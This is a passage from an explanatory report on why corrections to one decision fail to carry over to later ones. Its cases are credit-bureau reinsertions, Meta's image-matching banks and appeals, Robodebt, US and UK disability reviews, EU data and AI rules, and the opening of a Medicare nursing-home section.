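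According to the complaint, Experian has not set up procedures to compare the date of the first missed payment, the recent balance, the highest balance or the original creditor's name. These are the bottom four rows of Dana's table. The credit bureaus agreed in 2015 to require collectors to provide the original creditor's name, so if the allegation is right, Experian has been collecting a useful identifier without using it for matching. Of the four fields, only the highest balance would separate the two debts in Dana's case.

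The complaint also alleges that between February 2019 and February 2020, Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed entries instead of finishing its investigations within 30 days. Experian later processed the disputes, it says, and put some of the information back. A consumer who saw an entry disappear could reasonably have thought the deletion was a correction, even though nobody had yet looked at her evidence.

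Experian replied in April 2025 that the suit was too late and amounted to an attempt to make law through enforcement, according to the case summary in Law360's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. The second objection has some force on matching, because the statute requires "reasonable procedures" without naming any fields, and a company has to guess what a regulator will accept. But lenders often sell debts, and a procedure that fails whenever they do is hard to call reasonable. If Experian does check only for the same supplier, I think the CFPB has the stronger argument on this point.

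The timing objection depended on whether an agreement to pause the legal time limit covered Experian or, as Experian argued, only its parent company. According to the law firm Orrick (2025), the court held in August 2025 that claims about discrete violations between January 2018 and October 2021 were too late, but it let the CFPB amend its complaint to argue that both sides had meant to include Experian.

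The CFPB did so that month, and its current complaint still includes the claim of improper reinsertion. The court refused to dismiss the case on 22 October, and Experian filed its answer on 3 November. In January 2026 the court partly granted the CFPB's request to strike some of Experian's defences. The agency's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, still listed the exchange of evidence as ongoing in July 2026. The CFPB has dropped six other credit-reporting cases but kept this one, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

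### A corrected file and a reversed refusal

The records from Equifax and Experian concern the data behind credit decisions, and contain little about what happens when a lender refuses someone, reverses the refusal on review, and then makes another decision about the same person.

Many of the deletions may not be human overrides. The CFPB found that Equifax's usual process was almost entirely automated, and that in the vast majority of disputes Equifax accepted the supplier's answer without review. That answer may have come from someone at the supplier who examined the evidence, or from software. Returning data has to be matched to the earlier deletion in either case, but an automated deletion is weaker evidence that anyone judged the entry to be wrong.

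Suppose a lender's software refuses Dana a car loan because of her husband's debt, and a loan officer reads the bank's admission and approves her. Even if the lender stores the officer's reason and applies it to her next application, other lenders still see the debt because the approval didn't change her credit file.

The lender may not learn of the correction either. If Dana asks, the credit bureau must report the deletion to anyone she names who received a report containing the entry in the previous six months, or two years if the report was for employment. The provision does not require a lender that receives this notice to reconsider its refusal.

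## Correcting the shared source of repeated errors: content moderation

Dana's bank misreported a debt in one person's file, but a social media platform can repeat a single mistake across thousands of people because it checks everyone's posts against the same lists of banned images. Even after someone wins an appeal and gets their post back, the image may stay on the list and cause the platform to remove the next copy.

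### How one banned image removes many posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its lists Media Matching Service banks. When reviewers decide that an image breaks a rule, software computes a string of data from it, called a *hash*, and stores the hash in a bank. The software then compares the hashes of other users' images with the stored one.

Meta ties each bank to a policy and chooses what happens when an image matches, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). The software may delete the post, cover it with a warning screen or leave it alone. It can check images as people upload them and search posts that are already up.

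The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital rights group, told the Board that Meta probably uses perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar hashes. Suppose each hash has 64 binary digits, and the platform matches two images if their hashes differ in at most eight digits. A watermarked copy that differs in three digits would match, but a copy with a large caption across it might differ in twenty and be missed.

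Suppose that Lucía posts a harmless cartoon that Meta has added to its bank by mistake. The software removes it, she appeals, and a reviewer restores it, but the hash stays in the bank. If she or her sister posts the cartoon next week, the software will remove it again. If the software also checks existing posts against the bank, it can remove even the restored copy unless the system marks that copy as already reviewed.

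### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during widespread protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest but showed three officers kicking and beating someone on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". A reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to an image bank for criminal organisations, even though two reviewers were supposed to agree on each addition. In January 2022, the software found the post, which had been viewed three times, and removed it.

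The user appealed, but Meta kept the post down and changed its reason from the rule on dangerous organisations to the one on inciting violence. The Oversight Board found that 215 people who had posted the cartoon appealed, and 210 of them won. The user whose case reached the Board seems to have been one of the five who lost.

Meta's systems alerted its engineers to the pattern of removals and successful appeals around the time this user's post was removed. A month later, when the Board raised the case, the cartoon was still in the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told anyone responsible for reviewing the cartoon again. Meta then restored the post, reversed all the remaining removals of the cartoon and cancelled the resulting penalties on people's accounts. It refused to let the Board publish the total number of removals.

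Reviewers had answered the same question correctly 210 times, and software had counted their answers, but nobody with the power to change the bank had to act on the count by a deadline.

The 210 users who won their appeals also had little reason to take the matter further, because they had their posts back. A user who had lost an appeal had to bring the shared error to the Board, and people who never appealed depended on that user doing so. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted Meta to let users appeal an image's inclusion in the bank as well as the removal of their own post. Lucía could then challenge the hash, and a successful challenge would protect her sister too.

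### Banks of allowed images

Meta also banks some harmless images to prevent their removal, according to its case page, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. When staff find that an image was in an enforcement bank by mistake, they move it to an "ignore" bank.

This is a working form of override memory. If staff only deleted the hash, another reviewer could later add the cartoon to the bank again, much as a deleted debt can reappear on a credit file.

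Like a bank's list of cleared customers, a list of allowed images needs a limited scope. The ruling on the cartoon should prevent removals based on the image alone, but it should not protect a post that combines the cartoon with a call to burn down a particular police station. The platform also has to decide which list takes priority if an image is on both the allowed and banned lists, or if someone bans a slightly cropped version of an allowed image.

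### What Meta has changed since

The Board asked Meta to reassess banked images that attract many successful appeals, to limit how long this takes, and to publish error rates for each policy. Meta agreed to the first two in part. It said it was in the early stages of testing and rolling out a "hygiene sweep", which would use appeals to find patterns in the causes of wrongful removals. It also expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a group of matching images so that staff can review them again. The pause happens after a small number of successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of all appeals.

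Meta declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for individual banks could mislead because later steps may correct an early error. The cartoon case shows the weakness of this argument, because appeals corrected the decisions on 210 posts while the error in the bank kept causing more mistakes.

In May 2023, Meta (2023) reported that some teams were manually reviewing successful appeals to find wrongly banked images, and that it hoped to automate this work that year. Some teams now required at least three reviewers to agree before banking an image, and staff held periodic clean-up sprints. By November, Meta (2023) considered the recommendation on reassessment complete. The Board had asked Meta to tell it what appeal rates trigger a review, and to confirm publicly that the checks covered every bank targeting banned content. Meta's public update gave no rates and described a standard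 approach that would apply "where applicable". The Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* (2024) credited Meta only with "refining" this part of its system.

Meta took longer to adopt the deadline. In its report on the second half of 2024, it described a tool that detects when a banked image is matching a large volume of harmless posts. The tool pauses enforcement, and staff are expected to review the image within 36 hours. A year later, Meta added that if staff miss this target, it permanently suspends enforcement of that entry. Under the new procedure, neglecting an alert should lift the ban on an image rather than leave it in place, as happened with the cartoon in 2022.

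The new procedure, though, responds to a high number of matches rather than to appeals. An image that few people post may never trigger it, even if all of them win their appeals. A video of a massacre might trigger it by spreading fast, and if staff then missed the deadline, the software would stop removing the video. Meta shared the detailed guidance with the Board confidentially, so outsiders cannot check whether it exempts the most dangerous material.

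### A restored post removed through another channel

A correct bank would not have protected the Instagram account in a case the Board decided in November 2022. In January of that year the account, which describes itself as promoting British music, posted a 21-second clip of "Secrets Not Safe" by the rapper Chinx (OS). The track is drill, a kind of rap that often describes street violence. The Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review all posts containing the track and warned of retaliation between gangs. Meta's specialists decided that the clip contained a veiled threat and removed it.

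The promoter appealed within hours. Meta does not normally allow appeals against its specialists' decisions, but this one reached an ordinary reviewer by mistake, who found nothing wrong and restored the clip. Eight days later the police made a second request, and the specialists removed the clip again, according to the Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022).

People made the first removal, so the restoration was not strictly an override of an automated decision, but the case still shows how a ruling in one channel can fail to bind another. The Board found that Meta lacked enough evidence of a credible threat in the first place. The specialists had also misread the lyrics, taking "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, while the Board's experts read them as "gun" and "shot". Meta did have an argument for ignoring the restoration, because the ordinary reviewer had not seen the information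 from the police. If the second request contained new evidence, removing the clip again might have been reasonable.

Meta also added the clip to its matching bank, which led to 112 automated removals over seven months, in addition to the 52 posts that staff removed by hand. If a specialist team can overrule an appeal, it should have to see the earlier ruling and record what new information justifies a different result. Otherwise anyone with access to that team can get around the ruling by asking again.

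### Strikes and repeat account bans

A wrongful removal can also have a lasting effect through a *strike*, a penalty that counts towards the loss of an account. If the platform restored Lucía's cartoon without cancelling the strike, she would still be closer to a ban for something she was allowed to post.

When Meta removed Chinx (OS)'s own post of the track, the resulting strike took the artist's account over the limit, and Meta disabled it. Six months later, while the Board's case was still pending, an automated process permanently deleted the account. The Board then overturned the decision on the promoter's clip, but nobody could restore the artist's account. A platform therefore needs to preserve disabled accounts for as long as a pending appeal could affect one of their strikes.

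There is little public evidence on how often platforms restore an account and then wrongly ban it again. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that its enforcement mistakes in the United States have fallen by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce them. That total could fall sharply even if a small group of people kept losing the same accounts. The Oversight Board has only recently begun to review account-level enforcement, and Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* refers to the Board's first such review.

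European data also do not show how often platforms repeat decisions they have reversed. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain about removals and suspensions, and requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, but it does not require them to count repeats. Platforms must also submit a statement of reasons for each restriction to a public database, but the statement does not have to mention an earlier successful complaint. Meta's reports under the Act include account restrictions and the reasons for them.

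Suppose a platform bans Lucía in February, restores her account in March and bans her again in April. Its figures would show two restrictions and one reversal, just as they would if it had banned two people and restored one. To count repeat bans, the platform would have to link each new restriction to any earlier reversal for the same account and report how many rested on the same grounds.

### Tribunal wins that left Robodebt running

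The cartoon was one bad entry in a system that could have worked without it, whereas Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, used a faulty method. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency.

Someone might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income while claiming. Averaging made it look as though they had earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, and the agency could demand money back unless they produced evidence such as old payslips.

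From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone did not prove a debt. Those rulings settled only the debts before him. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the agency did not appeal to the next level, where a loss would have been public. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, examined how such rulings failed to stop the scheme. The government kept raising debts by averaging alone until November 2019, when it also conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. A judge later put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people.

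Both organisations could lose individual cases without fixing the cause of those losses. Meta's engineers seem to have neglected an alert, and a deadline for responding could fix that. The Australian government had counted on savings from the scheme, so an internal tally of lost appeals might not have persuaded it to change course. If an agency is unwilling to change, a trigger needs to pause the practice automatically, or at least make the lost appeals public.

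### When successful appeals should suspend a bank entry

One successful appeal does not prove that a bank entry is wrong, because the reviewer who granted it may have made a mistake. Suppose that 2% of a bank's entries are wrong, and that reviewers restore 90% of appealed posts that match a wrong entry and 5% of those that match a correct one. These figures are invented, but a platform could estimate its reviewers' error rates with seeded test images.

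Each successful appeal then multiplies the odds that the entry is wrong by 18 (90% divided by 5%), and each failed appeal divides them by 9.5.

| Successful appeals, with no failures | Chance that the entry is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 99% |

Whether to suspend the entry also depends on the harm of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the entry is wrong, *W* the harm of leaving a wrong entry in force during a review, and *D* the harm of suspending a correct one. Suspension is better when *p* × *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*. If the two harms are equal, the platform should suspend once *p* passes 50%, which happens at the second success. Waiting for a third success leaves some room for error in the assumptions.

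A simple count of successful appeals would often suspend correct entries for images that attract many appeals. If 100 people appeal against a correct entry, reviewers will mistakenly restore about five posts, and there is an 88% chance that they will restore at least three. A better rule would suspend an entry only when at least three appeals have succeeded and they make up at least half of all the appeals decided so far.

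If Meta had applied this rule to the Colombian cartoon and decided the appeals one at a time, it would have suspended the entry by the tenth decision, even if all five unsuccessful appeals had come first. Restoring everyone's posts then would have made up to 205 appeals unnecessary.

An obscure image may never attract three appeals, so a reviewer should check the entry itself after the first successful appeal. The software should keep enforcing the entry during the review.

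The threshold has to be higher for dangerous content. If wrongly allowing an image does 100 times as much harm as wrongly removing it, the platform should be about 99% sure before suspending the entry, and three successes are barely enough for that. At 10,000 times the harm, the platform would need five successes.

Even five may be too few, because the calculation assumes that reviewers err independently. If they all lack the same context, they may all restore the same threat. People who want to spread an image can also organise many appeals until enough succeed.

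The number of copies a pause lets through depends on how often people post the content. Automated systems removed the drill clip 112 times over seven months, or about once every two days. At that average rate, a 36-hour pause would have let through about one copy. If people were uploading a video of an attack 1,000 times an hour, the same pause would let through 36,000.

For some images, even one copy may be too many. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an explicit AI-generated image that appears to be based on a photo of a real woman. Meta's system automatically closed a user's report about the image, and then an appeal. After the Oversight Board took the case, Meta removed the image and added it to a bank of images that its software blocks. If three of the poster's friends won appeals and the software stopped blocking the image,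 blocking it again later would not erase copies people had saved.

The platform could use the same two triggers everywhere but vary what they do.

| Content | First successful appeal | Three successes, at least half of all appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Satire, news and political speech | A reviewer checks the entry | The software stops acting on matches until the review ends |
| Possible threats or praise of terrorism | A specialist checks the entry | A person checks each match before any removal |
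| Child abuse images and sexual images made or shared without consent | A specialist checks the entry urgently | The software keeps blocking matches, and a second specialist must confirm the entry by a deadline |

The middle row follows the Center for Democracy & Technology's suggestion that a human review any match where context matters, with automatic removal only for material that breaks the rules in every context. If reviewers miss the deadline for a political cartoon, the entry can lapse, as it would under Meta's current procedure. For child abuse images, a missed deadline should alert more senior staff and leave the block in place.

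If the review finds that the entry was wrong, the platform should move the image to the ignore bank, restore every post removed because of the entry, and cancel the resulting strikes. It should do this even for people who never appealed.

The count should include only appeals that reviewers granted because the image itself breaks no rule. A journalist may win an appeal for using a clip from a terrorist video in a news report, while the same clip remains banned as propaganda. Three such wins suggest that the platform needs an exception for news reports, and the bank entry may be correct.

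## Requiring a reason to depart from an earlier ruling: disability benefits

Suppose Irene's dispute had been about her walking instead of the warehouse wages. The first assessor thought she could walk 50 metres. An appeal officer read her surgeon's report, found that she could not, and restored her benefit. At the next review, her health has not changed, but a new assessor reads the same report, watches her cross a room and estimates that she could walk 60 metres.

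Under a departure rule, the assessor must first say what has changed since Irene's appeal. Nothing has changed, so she keeps her benefit. She would lose it if the agency told the assessor only to decide whether she qualifies today. Medicare has a similar rule for nursing-home cover after a successful appeal.

### How the same evidence leads to opposite results

| Evidence at the next review | Does she qualify today? | What has changed since the appeal? |
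|---|---|---|
| A new assessor reads the same report and estimates 60 metres | No | Nothing, so the benefit continues |
| She has seen no specialist for years, either before or since the appeal | Perhaps not, because her condition may be mild | Nothing, so the benefit continues |
| After an operation she can walk 200 metres | No | Her walking, so the benefit stops |
| The appeal officer misread "150 metres" in the report as "15" | No | Nothing, so the benefit continues unless the rule has an exception for errors |

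The second row resembles an American case. In a ruling that FindLaw reproduces, a claimant named Rice had gone without treatment for two and a half years before the government found him disabled. The court held that his continued failure to seek treatment was not evidence that he had improved.

Deciding afresh also gives each new assessor a chance to make a mistake. Suppose each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing someone in Irene's position, and their mistakes are independent. Over five annual reviews, the chance that at least one assessor wrongly refuses her is 67%. If a departure rule cuts the risk at each review to 5%, the chance over five years falls to 23%.

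The rule also protects mistakes in her favour. If the appeal officer was wrong, an assessor who decides afresh would probably notice at the first or second review, whereas one who can ask only what has changed might leave the error in place for years.

### The American reviews of 1981

From 1969 to 1976, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) required evidence of medical improvement before ending someone's disability benefits. It then dropped the requirement. In 1980, Congress was worried about the growing number of people on disability benefits and ordered the SSA to review most of their cases every three years.

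According to Collins and Erfle's *Social Security Disability Benefits Reform Act of 1984*, SSA had previously reviewed only about 150,000 cases a year. A draft audit then indicated that as many as one in five disabled workers on the rolls might be ineligible, at a cost of $2 billion a year. SSA started the new reviews in March 1981, nine months early. It selected cases using profiles that included age and how much a person had received in benefits, to find the people least likely to qualify.

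The Social Security Administration's *Legal Standard for Determining if Disability Continues* (2022) says that examiners at state agencies then considered only whether each person could currently work. About 45% of the people they reviewed in 1981 and 1982 lost their benefits, according to GAO's *Social Security Disability Programs* (2006). Collins and Erfle report that more than half of those who lost benefits got them back on appeal. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than 22 of every 100 people reviewed lost their benefits and later won them back.

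Gregory Ahart, a GAO official, told senators in 1982 that many of these people had received benefits for years and had improved little or not at all. He said they lost their benefits mainly because examiners treated each review as a new claim and gave the earlier finding no weight. Many people had also qualified under looser criteria. An earlier ruling can justifiably lapse if the written criteria change, but not if examiners have only become stricter.

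Most federal appeals courts ruled that SSA must either show some improvement or presume that the disability continued. SSA obeyed these rulings for the people who had sued, but it did not apply the rulings it disagreed with to anyone else, so other claimants had to litigate the same point again. By April 1984, nine states and territories were reviewing cases under court-ordered improvement standards, and 14 had stopped reviews because of court orders or their own decisions. The government then suspended the periodic reviews nationwide. That September, both houses of Congress passed a new standard with no votes against it.

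### The four grounds in the 1984 Act

Under the Act, SSA can find that someone's disability has ended only if substantial evidence supports one of four grounds.

| Ground | What the evidence must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Medical improvement | The person's condition has improved in a way that affects their ability to work | After an operation, someone can stand for a full shift |
| Therapy or technology | The condition has not improved, but a medical advance or vocational therapy makes work possible | Someone who lost a hand learns to use a new kind of prosthesis |
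| Better diagnosis | A new or improved technique shows that the condition is less disabling than the last decision assumed | A new type of scan rules out suspected nerve damage |
| Earlier error | The earlier decision was wrong, judging by the evidence at the time or by new evidence about that time | The first examiner relied on another patient's test results |

The person must also be able to do "substantial gainful activity", which roughly means work that pays more than a set monthly amount.

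Under further exceptions, SSA can stop benefits without any of the four grounds. These apply if the person obtained the earlier decision by fraud, is already doing substantial work, or cannot be found. They also apply if the person fails without good cause to cooperate with the review, or to follow treatment that should restore their ability to work. The standard does not protect children on the low-income programme when they turn 18, because SSA then decides their cases under the rules for new adult applicants.

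John Steele's case shows that the list excludes ordinary second opinions. In May 1980 a judge within SSA awarded him benefits for an anxiety disorder. A state agency ended them about a year later, and in 1982 a judge upheld that decision even though the medical evidence confirmed the same diagnosis. SSA argued that newer evidence showed his condition had never been as severe as first believed. In *Steele v. Heckler* (1984), the Eighth Circuit rejected this argument because none of that evidence involved a new or improved diagnostic technique or evaluation. SSA then had to review the case again under the new Act.

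The fourth ground could make the other three pointless, because an examiner who disagrees with an earlier decision can always call it an error. The House of Representatives wanted to require a clear error, but the final Act requires only substantial evidence of one. SSA compensated by writing narrow instructions. It told GAO that applying the exception more widely could let examiners substitute their own judgment for the original finding. Irene's agency would need a similar restriction, or the new assessor could write "earlier decision mistaken" and refuse her based on the 60-metre estimate.

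### A neutral decision without a presumption

The Act also requires examiners to decide on "a neutral basis". They may not draw any initial inference about whether someone is disabled from SSA's earlier finding that they were. This seems to conflict with the four grounds, which make the earlier decision hard to overturn.

The two are consistent because the earlier ruling settles only what was true at the time. An examiner must accept that Irene could not walk 50 metres when she won her appeal, but must not assume that this is still the case.

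A stronger rule would presume that someone found disabled remains so. The Eighth Circuit adopted this presumption in June 1984 and required SSA to first produce evidence of a legitimate reason to reconsider. The members of Congress who negotiated the final Act rejected this approach. Their report, the House of Representatives' *Social Security Disability Benefits Reform Act of 1984* (1984), said a presumption of eligibility might make it extremely difficult to remove ineligible people. They also worried that having no standard could imply the opposite presumption. They removed wording that would have put the burden of proof on claimants for some questions and on SSA for others.

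Suppose one doctor reports that Irene can now walk 200 metres, and an equally credible doctor reports no change. A presumption would decide the case in her favour. Under the neutral clause, the examiner has to work out which doctor is right without counting the earlier ruling as evidence for either.

But if nobody produces evidence of improvement and no other ground applies, her benefit continues. The standard therefore favours the earlier ruling when evidence is missing, even though Congress declined to assign a burden of proof. The Eighth Circuit seems to have read the Act this way, because it told SSA that the agency "must produce substantial evidence" of improvement in Steele's condition.

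Neutrality also limits what SSA can infer from its own predictions. SSA uses statistical formulas to score how likely each beneficiary is to have improved. People with high scores generally get a full medical review, while others first get a short questionnaire. According to GAO, SSA's policy is that examiners may not presume that someone has recovered because SSA selected them for review, so the score can't be the ground for ending the benefit.

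Irene's agency could treat her 0.82 score the same way. Staff could open her file because of the score, but they would need a separate reason to refuse her. If the agency wants the model to take the earlier ruling into account, it also has to decide how much weight a past override should carry in the score.

### What later audits found

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (1988), an early audit, found that SSA's regulations were consistent with the Act and that state agencies generally followed them. Administrators said the guidelines were clear.

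In 2006 GAO found more disagreement when it surveyed the directors of all 55 agencies that carry out the reviews, 54 of whom replied. It asked how much a person's ability to do basic work activities had to increase before examiners could find medical improvement. Of the 49 directors who answered this question, 17 said a large or very large increase, 24 said a moderate one, and eight said a minor increase or any at all. The same recovery could therefore end someone's benefits in one state but not in another.

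Thirty-one directors said their examiners presumed that the disability continued, contrary to the neutral clause. Some explained that people on the rolls had already proved their disability and that examiners had to show improvement to remove them. The mistake is easy to make because the four grounds do require evidence before benefits can end. GAO warned that the presumption might keep ineligible people on the rolls, but could not measure how often this happened.

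Examiners also disagreed about individual cases. One decided that a person with a back injury had improved, because the range of motion had increased and the test results did not match the reported pain. Six months later, another examiner used the same medical evidence, decided that the pain was consistent with the injury, and continued the benefits. GAO could not determine which examiner was right. Under a departure rule, examiners decide whether a person has improved rather than whether the person is disabled, and that decision can also require judgment.

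Between 1999 and 2005, about 2.8% of people who had a full medical review lost their benefits because of medical improvement, and another 2.1% lost them for failing to cooperate. These rates are far below the 45% of 1981 and 1982, but the standard may not explain the whole difference. The early reviews targeted people who seemed least likely to qualify. The rate also depends on whether decisions are counted before or after appeals. *Social Security Disability Programs* (Bertoni, 2014) gives a later figure of about 12% before appeals for adults on the insurance programme. GAO found no data that isolated the effect of the standard or showed what the correct rate would be.

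A panel report from the Social Security Advisory Board (2014) recommended keeping the standard and strengthening how SSA applied it. That April, Bertoni told Congress that SSA's guidance still contained no specific measure of the "minor" changes that examiners are supposed to disregard. SSA also had a backlog of 1.3 million reviews, and a departure rule can't correct a mistaken award that nobody reviews.

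In March 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) announced that it would move medical reviews from the state agencies to a federal unit. A single unit might apply a more consistent threshold, though it could also apply a stricter one everywhere. Two senior House Democrats asked GAO in August to examine the move (Office of Rep. John B. Larson, *Ranking Members Larson and Davis Call for Independent Review*, 2026).

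### When the earlier file is missing

To show that someone has improved, an examiner needs to know their earlier condition. Fifteen directors told GAO that cases decided on appeal were the most likely to lack adequate documentation. One judge explained that judges sometimes issue quick decisions and leave most of the evidence on tapes that nobody transcribes or puts in the file. In its guidance, SSA told judges to write enough to make a decision legally sufficient, but did not specifically tell them to include everything a later reviewer would need.

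In one case, a man had won benefits on appeal for recurrent stomach problems and depression. The file described his condition only in general terms, so the next examiner could not show that he had improved, and his benefits continued.

SSA applies the same default when it has lost an entire file. According to SSA's *Disability Determination Services (DDS) Reconstruction of Prior Folder Not Possible* (2023), staff first check whether current evidence is enough to continue the benefits. If it isn't, and they cannot rebuild the old medical records, they generally continue the benefits unless the person is doing substantial work or an exception such as fraud applies. They also enter a code for the reason, which would let SSA count how often missing records decide a case.

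In *Pack v. Heckler*, SSA had lost the file behind a 1975 award, and the court did not see how the agency could show improvement unless it proved that Pack no longer had any substantial impairment. Pack had become completely blind in one eye since the award. In *Halloran v. Colvin*, however, a court accepted that a lost file rules out a finding of improvement but did not accept that the regulation automatically requires benefits to continue.

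Irene's agency would also have to choose a default for when the record of her appeal is missing. If it decides her case afresh, she could lose her benefit because of the agency's poor record-keeping. If it continues her benefit, the agency pays, which gives it a reason to keep better records. The second option seems fairer, because only the agency controls the file.

The agency must also decide which earlier ruling to use for comparison. Under its regulations, SSA looks for improvement since its last review. Suppose that Irene could walk 20 metres at the time of her appeal and gains 10 metres each year. If each year's examiner dismisses the gain as minor and that review becomes the new baseline, she will be able to walk 70 metres after five years without anyone having found an improvement. The agency can avoid this by comparing how far she can walk now with the distance in the last ruling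 that measured her walking and decided the case on that basis.

### Britain's rules for replacing an award

Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of disability. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) needs a legal ground to replace an existing award, including one made by a tribunal. Pybus's *PIP* explains the rules through several rulings from 2016 and 2017. One regulation lets the DWP "determine afresh" whether someone meets the disability conditions, but the Upper Tribunal ruled that this power does not by itself allow the DWP to change the award.

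The DWP can depart from an earlier ruling if the person's circumstances have changed in a relevant way, or if the person failed without good cause to provide information or attend an assessment. It can replace a tribunal's award if the tribunal did not know about a material fact. It can also depart from a ruling because it has received medical evidence from a healthcare professional.

This last ground makes the rule much weaker than the American one. During a review, the DWP usually asks for an assessment, and the assessor's report can serve as the ground for reopening the award. If that report contained the 60-metre estimate, the DWP could reopen Irene's case and prefer the estimate to the tribunal's finding. Under the American standard, the estimate would not be enough to reopen her case unless it showed that her walking had improved or satisfied another ground.

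The DWP must still consider all the relevant evidence, not only the report, when it decides the outcome. That should include the evidence behind the earlier award. The ground for the new decision determines when it takes effect. If the DWP relies on medical evidence, the decision applies from the date it is made. If the DWP relies on a change in circumstances that reduces the award, the decision can apply from the earlier date when they changed, and the claimant may owe money.

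In two of the cases Pybus describes, where the claimants said that their condition and needs had not changed, the tribunal had a duty to explain briefly why it had not renewed the award. A tribunal does not have to consider the old medical reports, though, and it gives its explanation only after the claimant has lost the award and appealed. The DWP's decision notices often give few details about its grounds. In another case, the tribunal ignored the need for a ground and treated the review as a new claim, which an Upper Tribunal judge called "a pretty sorry tale".

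*Making PIP work* (Manji and Bannister, 2026), a report for the food bank charity Trussell, describes people who lose their awards at reassessment although their condition has not changed, then spend months in hardship while they appeal, usually successfully. Three-quarters of appealed PIP decisions are reversed. That figure excludes people who never appeal, and it does not show how many successful appellants had won before. Forum posts like Lorrainep's suggest that repeat losses happen, but they don't show how often.

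Manji and Bannister want the DWP to start each review with a short form that asks only what has changed. The DWP would then request evidence from the claimant's doctor and settle some cases without an assessment. Before assessing anyone else, it would tell them what the evidence has established and where the gaps are. Irene could then see whether the agency had overlooked her appeal before it made another decision. The report cites emerging evidence from Scotland's equivalent benefit that a lighter process can lead to similar awards.

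### Protection that grows with time

The US Department of Veterans Affairs makes some rulings harder to change as they get older. It rates veterans' disabilities as percentages, which determine their compensation. Once a rating has stayed the same for five years, regulations generally require the department to have evidence of sustained improvement before reducing it. The department also may not base the reduction on an examination less thorough than the one that supported the rating.

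After ten years, the department can withdraw its finding that a disability is connected to military service only if the finding was based on fraud or military records clearly show that the person lacked the required service or discharge status. After 20 years at or above a given rating, the department cannot reduce the rating below that level, even if the person has fully recovered, unless the rating was based on fraud.

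Two good reasons to protect older rulings are that people make long-term plans around their income and that old evidence becomes harder to find and judge. But age alone does not show that a ruling is right, since an award may have lasted 20 years only because nobody reviewed it.

Irene's agency could instead increase the protection each time an officer examines her walking and confirms the ruling. Renewals that software issues without a new examination should not count. Even after several confirmations, clear evidence of recovery should be enough to end the benefit.

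A simpler approach is to review people less often. The 1984 Act required SSA to set rules on the timing of reviews, partly for people who had recently won their benefits after long appeals. The British government has introduced minimum three-year awards for new PIP claimants over 25. Longer awards mean fewer chances for error, but the next assessor can still ignore the earlier ruling.

### What EU law says about the next decision

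The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. An organisation that corrects data must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Britain has its own version of these rules.

Irene could use this right to challenge the warehouse wages. If her agency let the employer's next filing restore them, it might also breach its duty to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate. In the dispute about her walking, she may not be able to prove that an assessor's honest estimate of 60 metres is inaccurate, because it is an opinion.

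The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If an organisation makes such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the decision, as is likely for public benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Neither rule explicitly requires the organisation to follow the result of a successful challenge in its next decision, or to explain why it later reached a different result. If a caseworker plays a real part in the second refusal, these safeguards may not apply.

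Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that human overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output in a particular case. The provision sets no requirement for how the system must treat that override when it next assesses the same person.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If Irene's agency kept its logs for only six months, they would be gone before her next annual review, though the agency would struggle to argue that so short a period suited the system's purpose.

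These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and other uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Even once they apply, if an officer overrode a decision to refuse Irene benefits one March, the agency could refuse her again the next March on the same evidence without breaching the provision on human oversight.

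## Repeated terminations of nursing-home cover after a successful appeal

Irene's agency reviews her once a year, but a patient in an American nursing home can win an appeal and receive another notice ending her cover a day or two later.

Medicare, the federal health cover for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, comes in two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for each service. In Medicare Advantage, which covers about half of enrollees, it pays private insurers a monthly amount for each member, however much care they need. Both forms can pay for up to 100 days a year in a skilled nursing facility, where patients get daily nursing or therapy, often after a hospital stay. The facility's medical staff decide when a patient in traditional Medicare can safely go home, but in Medicare Advantage the insurer's plan decides, as a lawyer at the Center for Medicare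 Advocacy explains in KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise*.

### What a successful appeal restores

A Medicare Advantage plan must give a patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before it ends her cover, according to AAPACN's *Resident Advocacy During Medicare Advantage Appeals*, an article for nursing-home staff. She can then appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare.

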